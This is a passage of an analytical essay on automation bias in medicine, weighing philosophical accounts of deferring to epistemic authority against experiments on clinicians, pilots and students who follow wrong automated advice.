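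The case of the doubtful clinician is difficult because the two replies to the sceptic lead to different conclusions. If confidence is irrelevant and a wrong result reveals overtrust, she shows strong automation bias. But the loan officer was at fault because he relied on a general record that he knew might not apply, whereas she relies on a record for nodules of this kind. The comparison with him is the better guide because it depends on what each of them knew at the time. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves allow that an unsure person who trusts a system more than her own judgement may be deliberating rationally. On that basis, the clinician shows no automation bias.

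The pressured radiologist does not show automation bias, because she never treats the tool as more credible than herself. Her workload is not the reason, since she had time to examine the nodule and recognise the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues compare such cases with a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could reliably predict future behaviour but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. They also mention doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system used to monitor prescribing, and risk being flagged as "overprescribers" or even losing their licences.

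They consider this kind of deference morally concerning, but attribute it to institutions rather than to trust in the machine. The two causes may become hard to separate. As they point out, such incentives can foster uncritical thinking over time, and a radiologist who accepts the tool's labels every day to avoid paperwork may eventually stop forming her own judgements.

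## The view that deferring to a more accurate system can be right

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a clinician may defer to a system that far outperforms people, but not when she has examined evidence that its answer is wrong. Some philosophers of expertise think she should defer even then, if the system is in fact more accurate than she is.

Defenders of this view start from the way people treat human experts. A patient whose cardiologist recommends a drug does not usually average the recommendation with her own hunch. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that because a layperson knows less than the expert about the expert's subject, "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A radiologist may be in the patient's position if software assesses lung nodules more accurately than she does.

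### Letting an authority's judgement replace one's own

Linda Zagzebski developed this idea in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. An epistemic authority is someone whose superior position on a subject gives other people a reason to believe what she believes. According to Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis, this reason "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them. She took the structure from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, drivers who accept the law's authority stop at a red light because the law requires it. They still know they are in a hurry, but neither that nor the risk of a fine plays a part in the decision.

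On Zagzebski's account, a person should defer to an authority, whatever its title, only if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working out the answer herself. The same tool might therefore be an authority for a junior doctor but not for a chest radiologist.

The main argument for pre-emption comes from Raz, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls it the Track Record Argument. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does on some range of questions. She makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's answer extra weight when the two differ. She is wrong only as often as the authority in cases where the extra weight changes her mind, but as often as before in the rest. Her record is therefore worse than the authority's, and she can match it only by following the authority every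 time.

Zagzebski supports this view with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right on 75 per cent of trials. People tend to predict green on about 75 per cent of trials. If they pick those trials at random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The imagined reader who followed her tool in 800 randomly chosen cases had the same problem. She would have done better by always following it, and better still by following it only when she was unsure. Raz's argument does not apply to this last policy, because he assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", and her confidence was relevant information.

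### Weighing an expert's judgement with other evidence

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers. An expert's opinion is evidence, often very strong, and a person should weigh it with everything else she knows, as jurors do with expert testimony.

Lackey points out that a person can follow an authority every time without setting her own reasons aside. She could weigh them and find the authority's opinion stronger each time, and her record would be just as good as if she had ignored them. Some policies would also do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when its answer is highly doubtful.

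This last policy works only for people whose doubts are reliable. A doctor can feel certain and be wrong, and whatever led her to a mistaken answer may also lead her to overrate it when she weighs it against the tool's. Paulina Sliwa makes a similar point about moral advice, which she thinks is useful partly because it ends reasoning that bias could distort.

Outrageous advice is a problem for pre-emption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed against them. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that the physician stops being an authority for the patient, because the patient trusts the physician's authority less than her own belief that nobody should take so many pills. Lackey objects that comparing the advice with what one already knows is a form of weighing. If the patient had set her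 other reasons aside, she would have no grounds for finding the advice outrageous.

Thomas Grundmann, who defends pre-emption in *Preemptive Authority*, agrees that pre-emption does not let people reject an expert's judgement simply because it is outrageous. He thinks this is correct because some outrageous expert judgements are true, and he argues that laypeople have other grounds for rejecting some of the false ones. A tool that can detect cancers radiologists cannot see would sometimes give true answers that look absurd to them.

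Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that pre-emption is especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree. If a doctor and a tool reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, the doctor should usually become more confident than either diagnosis alone would justify. She can't do this if the tool's opinion has replaced her own reasons.

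The dispute matters most when a clinician sees evidence against the tool's output. Suppose a radiologist notices a spiky margin on a nodule that her tool has labelled benign. On Zagzebski's view, if the tool is an authority for her, the margin should not affect what she believes about the nodule. On Lackey's view, the radiologist should treat the margin as evidence, though it may not be enough to change her conclusion.

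Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of such nodules are cancerous, and that the tool labels 90 per cent of the harmless ones and 10 per cent of the cancers "benign". That label alone reduces the chance of cancer to 2.7 per cent. Suppose also that a spiky margin is nine times as common in cancers as in harmless nodules. If the tool ignores margins and its error rates are the same whether or not the margin is spiky, a spiky margin raises the chance of cancer back to 20 per cent. But if the tool has already given the margin its full weight, the chance remains 2.7 per cent, and counting the margin again would be the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

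Pre-emption gives the right answer when the tool has already used the clinician's evidence at least as well as she could. Weighing gives the right answer either way, as long as she knows how much of her evidence the tool has used. Weighing is therefore the better theory, but it is harder to practise because vendors rarely give clinicians this information and clinicians may misjudge it.

### Statistical rules and clinical judgement

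In 1954, long before medical AI existed, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules, such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would reoffend. In every study, the rules did at least as well as the clinicians. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his 1996 preface, which cites a later review of 136 studies and reports that no more than 5 per cent of them favoured the clinicians. That review, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, found that the rules were only about 10 per cent more accurate on average, with many ties.

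Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl explained the advantage of statistical rules over clinicians' judgment in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A rule always produces the same result from the same data, whereas a clinician's judgment varies with tiredness, recent cases and the order in which she reads the information. The rule also weights each fact by how well it has predicted outcomes. Clinicians seldom find out what happened to their patients, so they have little chance to learn these weights.

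In one example from the 1989 article, pathologists rated nine features of biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and judged the overall severity of each case. Their severity judgements had virtually no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival to some extent. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but could not combine it well.

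Another example tests Raz's argument almost directly. Lewis Goldberg devised a simple rule that used scores on a personality questionnaire to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. It was right in 70 per cent of cases, and none of the 29 clinicians who judged the same profiles did as well. Researchers then gave some of the judges the rule's answer for each profile. These judges knew how accurate the rule was and could use or ignore it. Most improved a little, but all would have done better by always following the rule.

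These results do not show that clinicians should defer to every formula. The 70 per cent rule was only slightly better than the best judge. Many of the studies also gave the clinician and the formula the same information, whereas a doctor at the bedside often knows things the software does not.

### The broken leg

Meehl discussed when knowledge that an equation lacks justifies overriding its prediction. In his example, an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would still use the equation. Broken legs are so rare that the equation does not include them, but anyone can recognise one, and a professor who has one will almost certainly not go.

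Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this exception but argued that clinicians invoke it too often. When clinicians can override a rule, they reverse more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. Dawes and colleagues suggested that clinicians who overrode less often might do better than the rule, but noted that nobody had studied this properly. Similarly, the doctors in the ear-disease study were usually wrong when they rejected the AI's recommendation.

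Even a skilled clinician can reduce accuracy by overriding a tool. Suppose a tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a radiologist thinks it is wrong on 100 of the 1,000. If she were guessing, she would be right about roughly 10 of those 100. She does much better and is right about 30. Yet if she overrides all 100, she corrects 30 answers and makes 70 correct ones wrong, so the total correct falls from 900 to 860. On a yes-or-no question where all errors are equally bad, overriding is worthwhile only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases where the clinician overrides it.

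In medicine, errors are rarely equally bad. If all 100 overrides changed "benign" to "suspicious", the radiologist would catch 30 cancers but also order 70 unnecessary follow-ups, which most patients would probably accept. Meehl's warning applies more strongly when the tool flags a nodule and she dismisses it.

### Can a medical AI be an authority?

The older rules were short formulas that anyone could inspect, but a modern image classifier is much harder to understand. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny that such a system can be an authority in medicine. They draw on Dylan Popowicz, who argues that doctors' authority comes from the method of inquiry they have learned, not from any personal contact with the truth. Medical science uses evidence to test hypotheses about causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in a dataset. Medicine seeks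 to know why something is true as well as whether it is, and they conclude that AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice.

The philosopher Alex London argues that what matters is whether a system produces accurate results. He points out that doctors prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it worked, and that much of their other advice rests on experience instead of theory. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to fill such gaps in knowledge, for instance with randomised trials, and that accepting something merely because it works is a practical decision, not a reason to think it true.

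The appeal to randomised trials partly supports London's view. A trial can show that lithium works without showing how, and researchers can run the same kind of trial on an AI. Deciding whether a nodule is cancerous also means identifying what is there, and doctors can do that with a reliable correlation. They already trust many blood tests for this reason.

For treatment, the objection is much stronger. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The correlation was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A doctor who deferred to the model and sent these patients home would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. Even when a model's high accuracy is a reason to believe its prediction, it is a poor reason to act on that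 prediction if the action changes the conditions behind it.

Some philosophers also argue that a machine cannot be an authority because it does not understand anything. Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, who say that understanding requires being able to recognise that something is true and appreciate why its truth matters. This may be a good reason not to call software an expert, but it does not determine whether people should follow its advice. People trust a thermometer reading over their own sense of whether a child has a fever, even though the thermometer does not understand fevers.

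The best defence of deferring to an AI system is that testing has shown it to be reliable. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* describes Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's argument that people can regard a system as reliable without seeing how it works, if it has been adequately tested, validated and overseen. The same article warns against treating reliable output as authority. Clinicians seem to make a similar distinction. In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, obstetricians and midwives said they would include a reliable system in their decisions about monitoring babies' heart rates during labour, but they did not regard it as an authority that could oblige them to change their beliefs.

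Someone still has to establish that the system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that this assessment must account for the system's users and the ethical stakes, and that it typically requires institutions to divide the work. A radiologist cannot validate her software between patients, so she has to rely on regulators and her hospital. In a regulatory decision that goes further than most, mentioned by Kerasidou and Kerasidou, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the British health service on treatments and technologies, has approved a skin-cancer detection system that can also work autonomously.

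### How AI compares with clinicians

Whether AI is more accurate than doctors depends on the task, but it has done very well on written cases. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors descriptions of patients and let half the doctors use ChatGPT. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with ChatGPT and 74 per cent without it. ChatGPT alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. As with Goldberg's rule, people had access to a more accurate system but gained little from its advice. The comparison slightly favours ChatGPT, because researchers wrote the prompts when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own.

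*AI in Medicine* (2025) criticises the headlines that followed this trial and points to "glaring scientific gaps in transparency, validation, and bias control" in medical AI. A written case is also easier to assess than a patient because its author has already chosen the facts to include.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which participants had to ask questions and order tests, and received only the information they requested. The most accurate version of their system diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 per cent on a subset. The doctors were generalists who could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

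Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in 2025 that o1, a language model from OpenAI, did as well as or better than two experienced doctors when all three diagnosed real emergency patients from their written records. The models in these studies are already old. The claim that AI can't outperform doctors at diagnosis from written information is no longer a plausible reason to reject deference. But a radiologist can't learn the error rate of her own nodule software from these results, and a system that did not meet the patient may lack a fact that she can see.

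### When the clinician cannot check

If a system is more accurate than its users and they can't check it, they may have no real choice about whether to follow it. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, discuss life-critical settings where a clinician can't assess on the spot whether an output is sound. They argue that if she rejects it, she takes a moral risk she can't justify at the time, so she is morally obliged to comply. They call this harmful epistemic dependence.

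Suppose software in an intensive-care unit recommends an urgent change of drug, and the doctor has a doubt that she cannot put into words. If she refuses and the patient dies, she will have nothing to justify her refusal, so she is under an obligation to comply. This obligation arises because she cannot assess the software's output, and complying therefore looks safer even when the system is mediocre. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven think that better design of the clinician's digital environment can address the problem. Deferring may still be the right decision at that moment, while the hospital is at fault for having left her no alternative.

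### Deferring, overruling or asking a colleague

Doctors who can check the software's advice will still sometimes disagree with it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss three policies for handling such disagreements, using an imagined 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of intestinal bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient closely without drugs. The evidence on such small clots is mixed, and the patient is worried about bleeding.

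Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that, as far as knowledge is concerned, a doctor ought to align her verdict with a superior AI's, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues object that the doctor has evidence the system lacks, including the patient's appearance and fears. They also think that researchers often exaggerate AI's accuracy, but the recent comparisons weaken that objection for diagnosis. They argue more convincingly that accuracy does not settle a choice of treatment, because patients can reasonably differ about how much risk of bleeding to accept.

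Many guidelines require that a human be able to overrule the system, but they seldom specify when the human should do so. Pozzi and colleagues note that overruling can also hurt people. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people.

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's must ask another doctor. A colleague can give reasons and share responsibility, which software cannot do in the same way. But the clot may need prompt treatment, and the second doctor might disagree with both the first doctor and the AI.

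The rule also doesn't require a second opinion when the doctor and the AI agree. In the earlier example of 4,000 scans, a hospital that followed Kempt and Nagel would seek 1,000 second opinions and still miss all 100 errors that the reader and her tool shared. Pozzi and colleagues call it "false confirmation" when a mistaken AI strengthens a doctor's confidence in the same mistake.

They would have the doctor treat disagreement as a reason to reconsider. She could repeat a test, look for more evidence or adjust the treatment, perhaps by giving a short course of blood thinner. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, similarly describes assistive AI as an "epistemic nudge", not as the clinician's superior or peer. This fits the weighing view, but a compromise isn't automatically better than either plan. If the clot is harmless, even a short course only adds a risk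 of bleeding. The doctor should change the treatment because the recommendation has changed her estimate of the danger, not just to compromise.

### When deference is warranted

Deferring to a tool is justified only when its accuracy is known for patients like the one being treated. A tool that is accurate overall can still perform poorly on a rare type of nodule or on images from an unfamiliar scanner. The most useful figure is how often the tool is right when it disagrees with clinicians about as skilled as the one using it.

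The tool's errors should also be reasonably independent of the clinician's. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens suggest that deferring is reasonable partly because an algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That is some evidence of quality, but a tool that learned from radiologists' readings may also have learned their common mistakes. If its developers tested it against similar readings, they will have scored those shared mistakes as correct. Biopsy results are a much better basis for claiming that a tool can catch its users' mistakes.

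Finally, the clinician should have no specific reason to doubt the tool in this case. Lange's conditions cover reasons such as a question outside the tool's proven domain or evidence that the tool probably did not use. A vague feeling that the tool is wrong is a much weaker reason, unless the clinician has a record of being right when she feels that way. The weighing view handles this requirement better than strict pre-emption does, because she has to keep considering her own evidence to notice that the case is an exception.

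### The four radiologists

In the doubtful case, the radiologist defers for good reasons. She knows the tool's record on nodules of this kind, has only a weak opinion herself and has found no particular reason to doubt its label. Zagzebski could say that the label replaces her judgement, and Lackey could say that it outweighs her judgement. Both would have her accept the label if the tool's errors are not simply copies of her own.

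Zagzebski and Lackey may disagree about the case where the radiologist is confident. If the tool were an authority for her even on nodules with clear warning signs, Zagzebski's thesis would require her to set those signs aside, while Lackey would have her weigh them. The spiky margin is visible in the image, so the tool may have taken it into account. If the tool reads only the current scan, the growth since the last one is closer to a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the tool lacks. She should not defer unless she knows that the tool compares scans and that it is more accurate than radiologists even when they are this confident.

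Under strict pre-emption, a radiologist loses nothing by leaving a scan unread, because she would have to set her own reading aside anyway. But without opening the images, she can't tell whether the scan is blurred, unusual or otherwise a poor case for the tool. A hospital with strong evidence of how well the tool performs on its own might reasonably decide that no radiologist needs to read certain scans. It should then say so, and not have her sign a report that implies she looked.

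This view does not support the pressured radiologist's decision to sign the report. Zagzebski and Lackey disagree about how an expert's judgement should affect a person's beliefs, but the tool's label did not change the radiologist's belief. She still thought the label was wrong when she signed.

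## Do clinicians who follow wrong advice overlook the evidence or discount it?

In the confident case, the radiologist sees the nodule's spiky margin, knows what it means and follows the tool anyway. The reviewer who doubted that strong automation bias exists doubted that anyone does this. People who follow a machine against good evidence may simply not have noticed the evidence. If so, what looks like strong automation bias is inattention rather than deference.

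A radiologist could come to accept a "benign" label on a nodule with a spiky margin in four ways. She might not look at the margin. She might look at it without taking it in, as drivers sometimes look straight at a cyclist without seeing them. She might take it in but misremember it, or reinterpret it to fit the label, for example as an old scar. Or she might interpret the margin correctly but give it less weight than the label, which is discounting. Only discounting is clearly strong automation bias, and it is a mistake only if she gives the label more weight than its accuracy record justifies.

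Her signed report would be the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know where she looked, what she noticed and what she still believed when she signed.

### Pilots who remembered signs of a fire

Six years after the engine-fire study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published another simulator experiment. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During one flight, the automation falsely warned of an engine fire, and every pilot shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67 per cent recalled supporting signs of a fire, although no such signs had been present.

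These false memories are evidence against discounting, because a pilot who believes that other signs confirmed the fire does not think he is overriding any evidence. But the memories may have formed after the decision, as the pilots tried to explain it. In that case, some pilots could have known at the time that no other sign supported the warning and trusted it anyway. The remaining third reported no imaginary signs and still shut down the engine.

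A missing sign is also easier to overlook than a visible one. The pilots had to notice that nothing else suggested a fire, whereas the spiky margin is visible on the radiologist's image.

### Looking without seeing

Eye-tracking can show whether people look at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes an experiment in which air-traffic controllers used software that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the software missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar relatively little.

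People can look at evidence and still miss it. In a 1997 experiment, Duley and colleagues laid the display that participants had to monitor over the display for their main task, so that both were in the same line of sight. Participants still missed failures of the automation, apparently because their attention was elsewhere. In a 2001 experiment on aircraft icing, pilots followed wrong recommendations although the feel of the aircraft contradicted them. They could feel this evidence without looking anywhere, but they may not have noticed it.

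Eye-tracking can therefore establish that someone did not look, but not that someone who looked also saw.

### Errors after a complete check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also asked participants what they had seen. The participants were engineering students running a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. The students could check it against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, and the computer logged every click. The researchers warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

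In the first experiment, the aid gave 42 students 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of them followed the wrong diagnosis, although 13 of 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but the other 11 had opened all of those readings.

These 11 students checked the evidence, but their timing suggests that they overlooked it rather than discounted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who missed it spent their usual time. Manzey and colleagues infer that those who missed it kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. They compare this to a 2007 simulator study in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight system's mode and still got the mode wrong.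 The timing isn't conclusive, because a student who noticed an odd reading and immediately blamed a faulty sensor would not have spent longer on it either.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested the idea more directly. The session ended with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew of all the contrary readings and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked, so the questions were not unreasonably hard.

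Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Like the pilots, they misremembered the evidence as consistent with the machine's advice. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to inattention. The students had little time to forget before they were questioned, which supports that explanation. But a student might also have noticed the low flow and then reinterpreted it after accepting the diagnosis.

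Discounting accounted for only one of the 11 errors, but with so few errors its true share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. The task also made discounting unlikely, because the readings contradicted the aid unequivocally and a student who took them in had no good reason to believe the aid. Medical evidence such as a spiky margin is rarely so decisive, so discounting could well be more common in medicine than in process control.

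The students' errors depended on more than their trust in the aid. Half of the 88 had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. In the longer sessions, trust slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but students who had seen it fail kept checking almost everything. However, the caution people learn can be limited to the kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some participants with an aid that sometimes failed to raise the alarm. These participants became better at noticing missing alarms but checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than before.

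### Acting against one's own judgement

Another approach is to look for people who form their own judgement and then act against it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, did this with a trust game, in which a player decides whether to cooperate with a partner who may reciprocate or exploit them. Cooperation against the player's own strong judgement rose from 6 to 44 per cent under AI advice.

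Players who had reached a strong judgement must have taken in some evidence for it, so overlooking the evidence is a poor explanation for why they followed the advice. But they may no longer have held that judgement when they acted. A player might have changed her mind because she supposed the AI knew something about her partner that she did not. In that case she did weigh the advice, and whether she weighed it badly depends on how accurate she had reason to think the AI was.

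The game suggests that a strong opinion protects people less from contrary advice than one might hope, but it can't show how often clinicians give way. A radiologist has spent years learning what a spiky margin means, while few people have any training in predicting whether a stranger will cooperate. The radiologist also has a patient and a professional licence to think about. Cooperating is also respectable, so some players may have welcomed an excuse to cooperate.

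*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reports that in the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its classification of aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. The system fired on a British and an American jet, and three aircrew died. The operators had evidently noticed a reason to distrust the system, but that is different from recognising that a particular aircraft was friendly. Operators who feared an attack may have thought it safer to fire.

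### Doctors and patients who contradict the label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors evidence against an AI's labels one patient at a time. They recruited 105 self-reported doctors online for one experiment and 118 for another. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease and could give each patient an unproven drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

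The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
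| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high" group | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low" group | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors almost certainly looked at the outcomes, which appeared right after each decision, although nobody tracked their eyes. But the outcomes contradicted the AI only as a pattern across 60 patients, which the doctors had to track from memory.

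The participants' own decisions made the pattern harder to see. In the experiment with the effective drug, they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65 per cent of that group recovered, compared with 48 per cent of the other group. A doctor who compared only the two groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

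With the useless drug, the two groups recovered equally often, but the doctors saw about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and only eight in the "low sensitivity" group. Vinas and colleagues describe a causal illusion, in which people overrate a treatment because both the treatment and recovery are frequent. Doctors who gave the useless drug to more "low sensitivity" patients tended to rate it as more effective for those patients, with a correlation of 0.57.

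So the doctors may have assembled the evidence badly instead of discounting it. Two other results also cast doubt on deference to the AI as an explanation. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more. Vinas and colleagues earlier found the same pattern among internet users, in a version of the task that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI.

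Vinas and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. This might excuse whom they chose to treat, but it doesn't explain why they rated a useless drug so highly. On average, each doctor withheld the drug from about 25 patients and saw about 18 of them recover.

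### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

Doctors who examine a patient before seeing any advice have had a chance to form their own view. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and rated their confidence. Then they saw an AI's recommended doses and could change their own.

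The researchers had invented the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. For 92 per cent of the unsafe ones, they would stop the recommendation or ask for senior help, which left only about six cases out of 76 in which a doctor would do neither.

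Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. They fixed their eyes on the AI's screen an average of 960 times after unsafe advice, compared with 700 after safe advice, but did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors did not investigate why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had only just examined the patient, and there may be nothing to investigate when a dose is absurd.

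Unsafe advice did influence some prescriptions, mostly those of doctors who asked for a second opinion. This fits the sceptic's suggestion that people defer to a machine when they are unsure of themselves.

Each doctor also faced one scripted challenge, in which the nurse tried up to three times to change their mind about whether to stop unsafe advice. Two junior doctors who had said they would stop it then agreed to let it through. They are the experiment's closest examples of doctors recognising a danger and going along with it, though a colleague had to persuade them.

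The experiment largely rules out the possibility that doctors accepted unsafe advice because they failed to examine the patient. It can't distinguish between inattention, misremembering and discounting the evidence, because the researchers did not ask the doctors who accepted unsafe advice what they remembered of the patient. The researchers compared gaze under safe and unsafe advice, but not between doctors who caught the danger and those who missed it. Comparing those two groups would have shown little anyway, because there were so few misses and only half of the doctors had eye-tracking data.

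### Low trust and frequent acceptance

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pattern that looks more like discounting. In this online pilot study, 59 nurses and nine doctors each read 21 short case descriptions with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. For each case, they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, rated it, and then learned whether it was correct.

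Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, counting 26 cases in which they recorded no decision. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. This lower trust may not mean that they sensed something was wrong and accepted the advice anyway.

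The averages do not support this conclusion. If every participant who accepted a recommendation gave it a trust rating of 5, and everyone who rejected one gave it a 3, the acceptance rates in this study would produce an average rating of 4.67 for correct advice and 4.00 for wrong advice. That would reproduce most of the observed gap even though nobody had accepted advice they distrusted. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them.

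The trust score also partly measures reliance, because one of the three ratings it averages is how likely the participant would be to act on the recommendation. Participants gave these ratings after answering the accept-or-reject question on the same screen, so some may have adjusted them to match their decision. Because participants didn't give their own diagnosis first, an accepted error might reflect careless reading, ignorance of the condition or a reasoned change of mind.

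The participants knew that the AI could be wrong. Twenty-eight of the 68 accepted its first wrong recommendation and were then told it was an error, yet these 28 accepted about half of the later wrong recommendations. The cases differed in content, so this is not a clean test of whether participants learned from the feedback, but not knowing that the AI makes mistakes is not a good explanation for most of the errors.

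### An experiment that could isolate discounting

None of these medical experiments clearly shows a clinician who sees the contrary evidence, still believes it, and follows the machine because it is a machine. Each lacked some of the measurements needed to do so.

| Experiment | Own answer first? | Confidence in it? | Record of looking? | Test of recall? | What participants knew of the tool's accuracy |
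|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | No | No | Log of readings opened | Yes | High but imperfect |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Only what patients' recoveries revealed |
| Festor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Eye-tracking for half | No | Successful tests on past data, but no figure |
| Choudhury and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Only what feedback revealed |

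A better experiment would give practising radiologists scans with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Each radiologist would first read a scan alone, mark any warning signs and estimate the chance of cancer. She would then see the tool's label while an eye-tracker recorded where she looked. On some scans she would instead get a second look without a label, to measure how often she changes her mind without advice. Finally, she would describe the nodule again, give a new estimate and submit a report.

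If she marked a spiky margin at the start and later described it as smooth, she misremembered or reinterpreted it. If she still described it as spiky but lowered her estimate, she gave the label more weight than the margin. In that case, the researchers would need to know the tool's accuracy to judge whether she lowered her estimate too much.

Suppose that she first puts the chance of cancer at 80 per cent. Among nodules she rates this way, the tool labels 90 per cent of the harmless ones and 10 per cent of the cancers "benign". A "benign" label should then lower the odds of cancer from 4:1 to 4:9, a chance of about 31 per cent. If her new estimate is near 30 per cent, she has weighed the label correctly. If it is 5 per cent, she has given the label too much weight, which would be strong automation bias. If she still says 70 per cent but reports the nodule as benign, she is in the position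 of the pressured radiologist, and her trust in the tool is not the problem.

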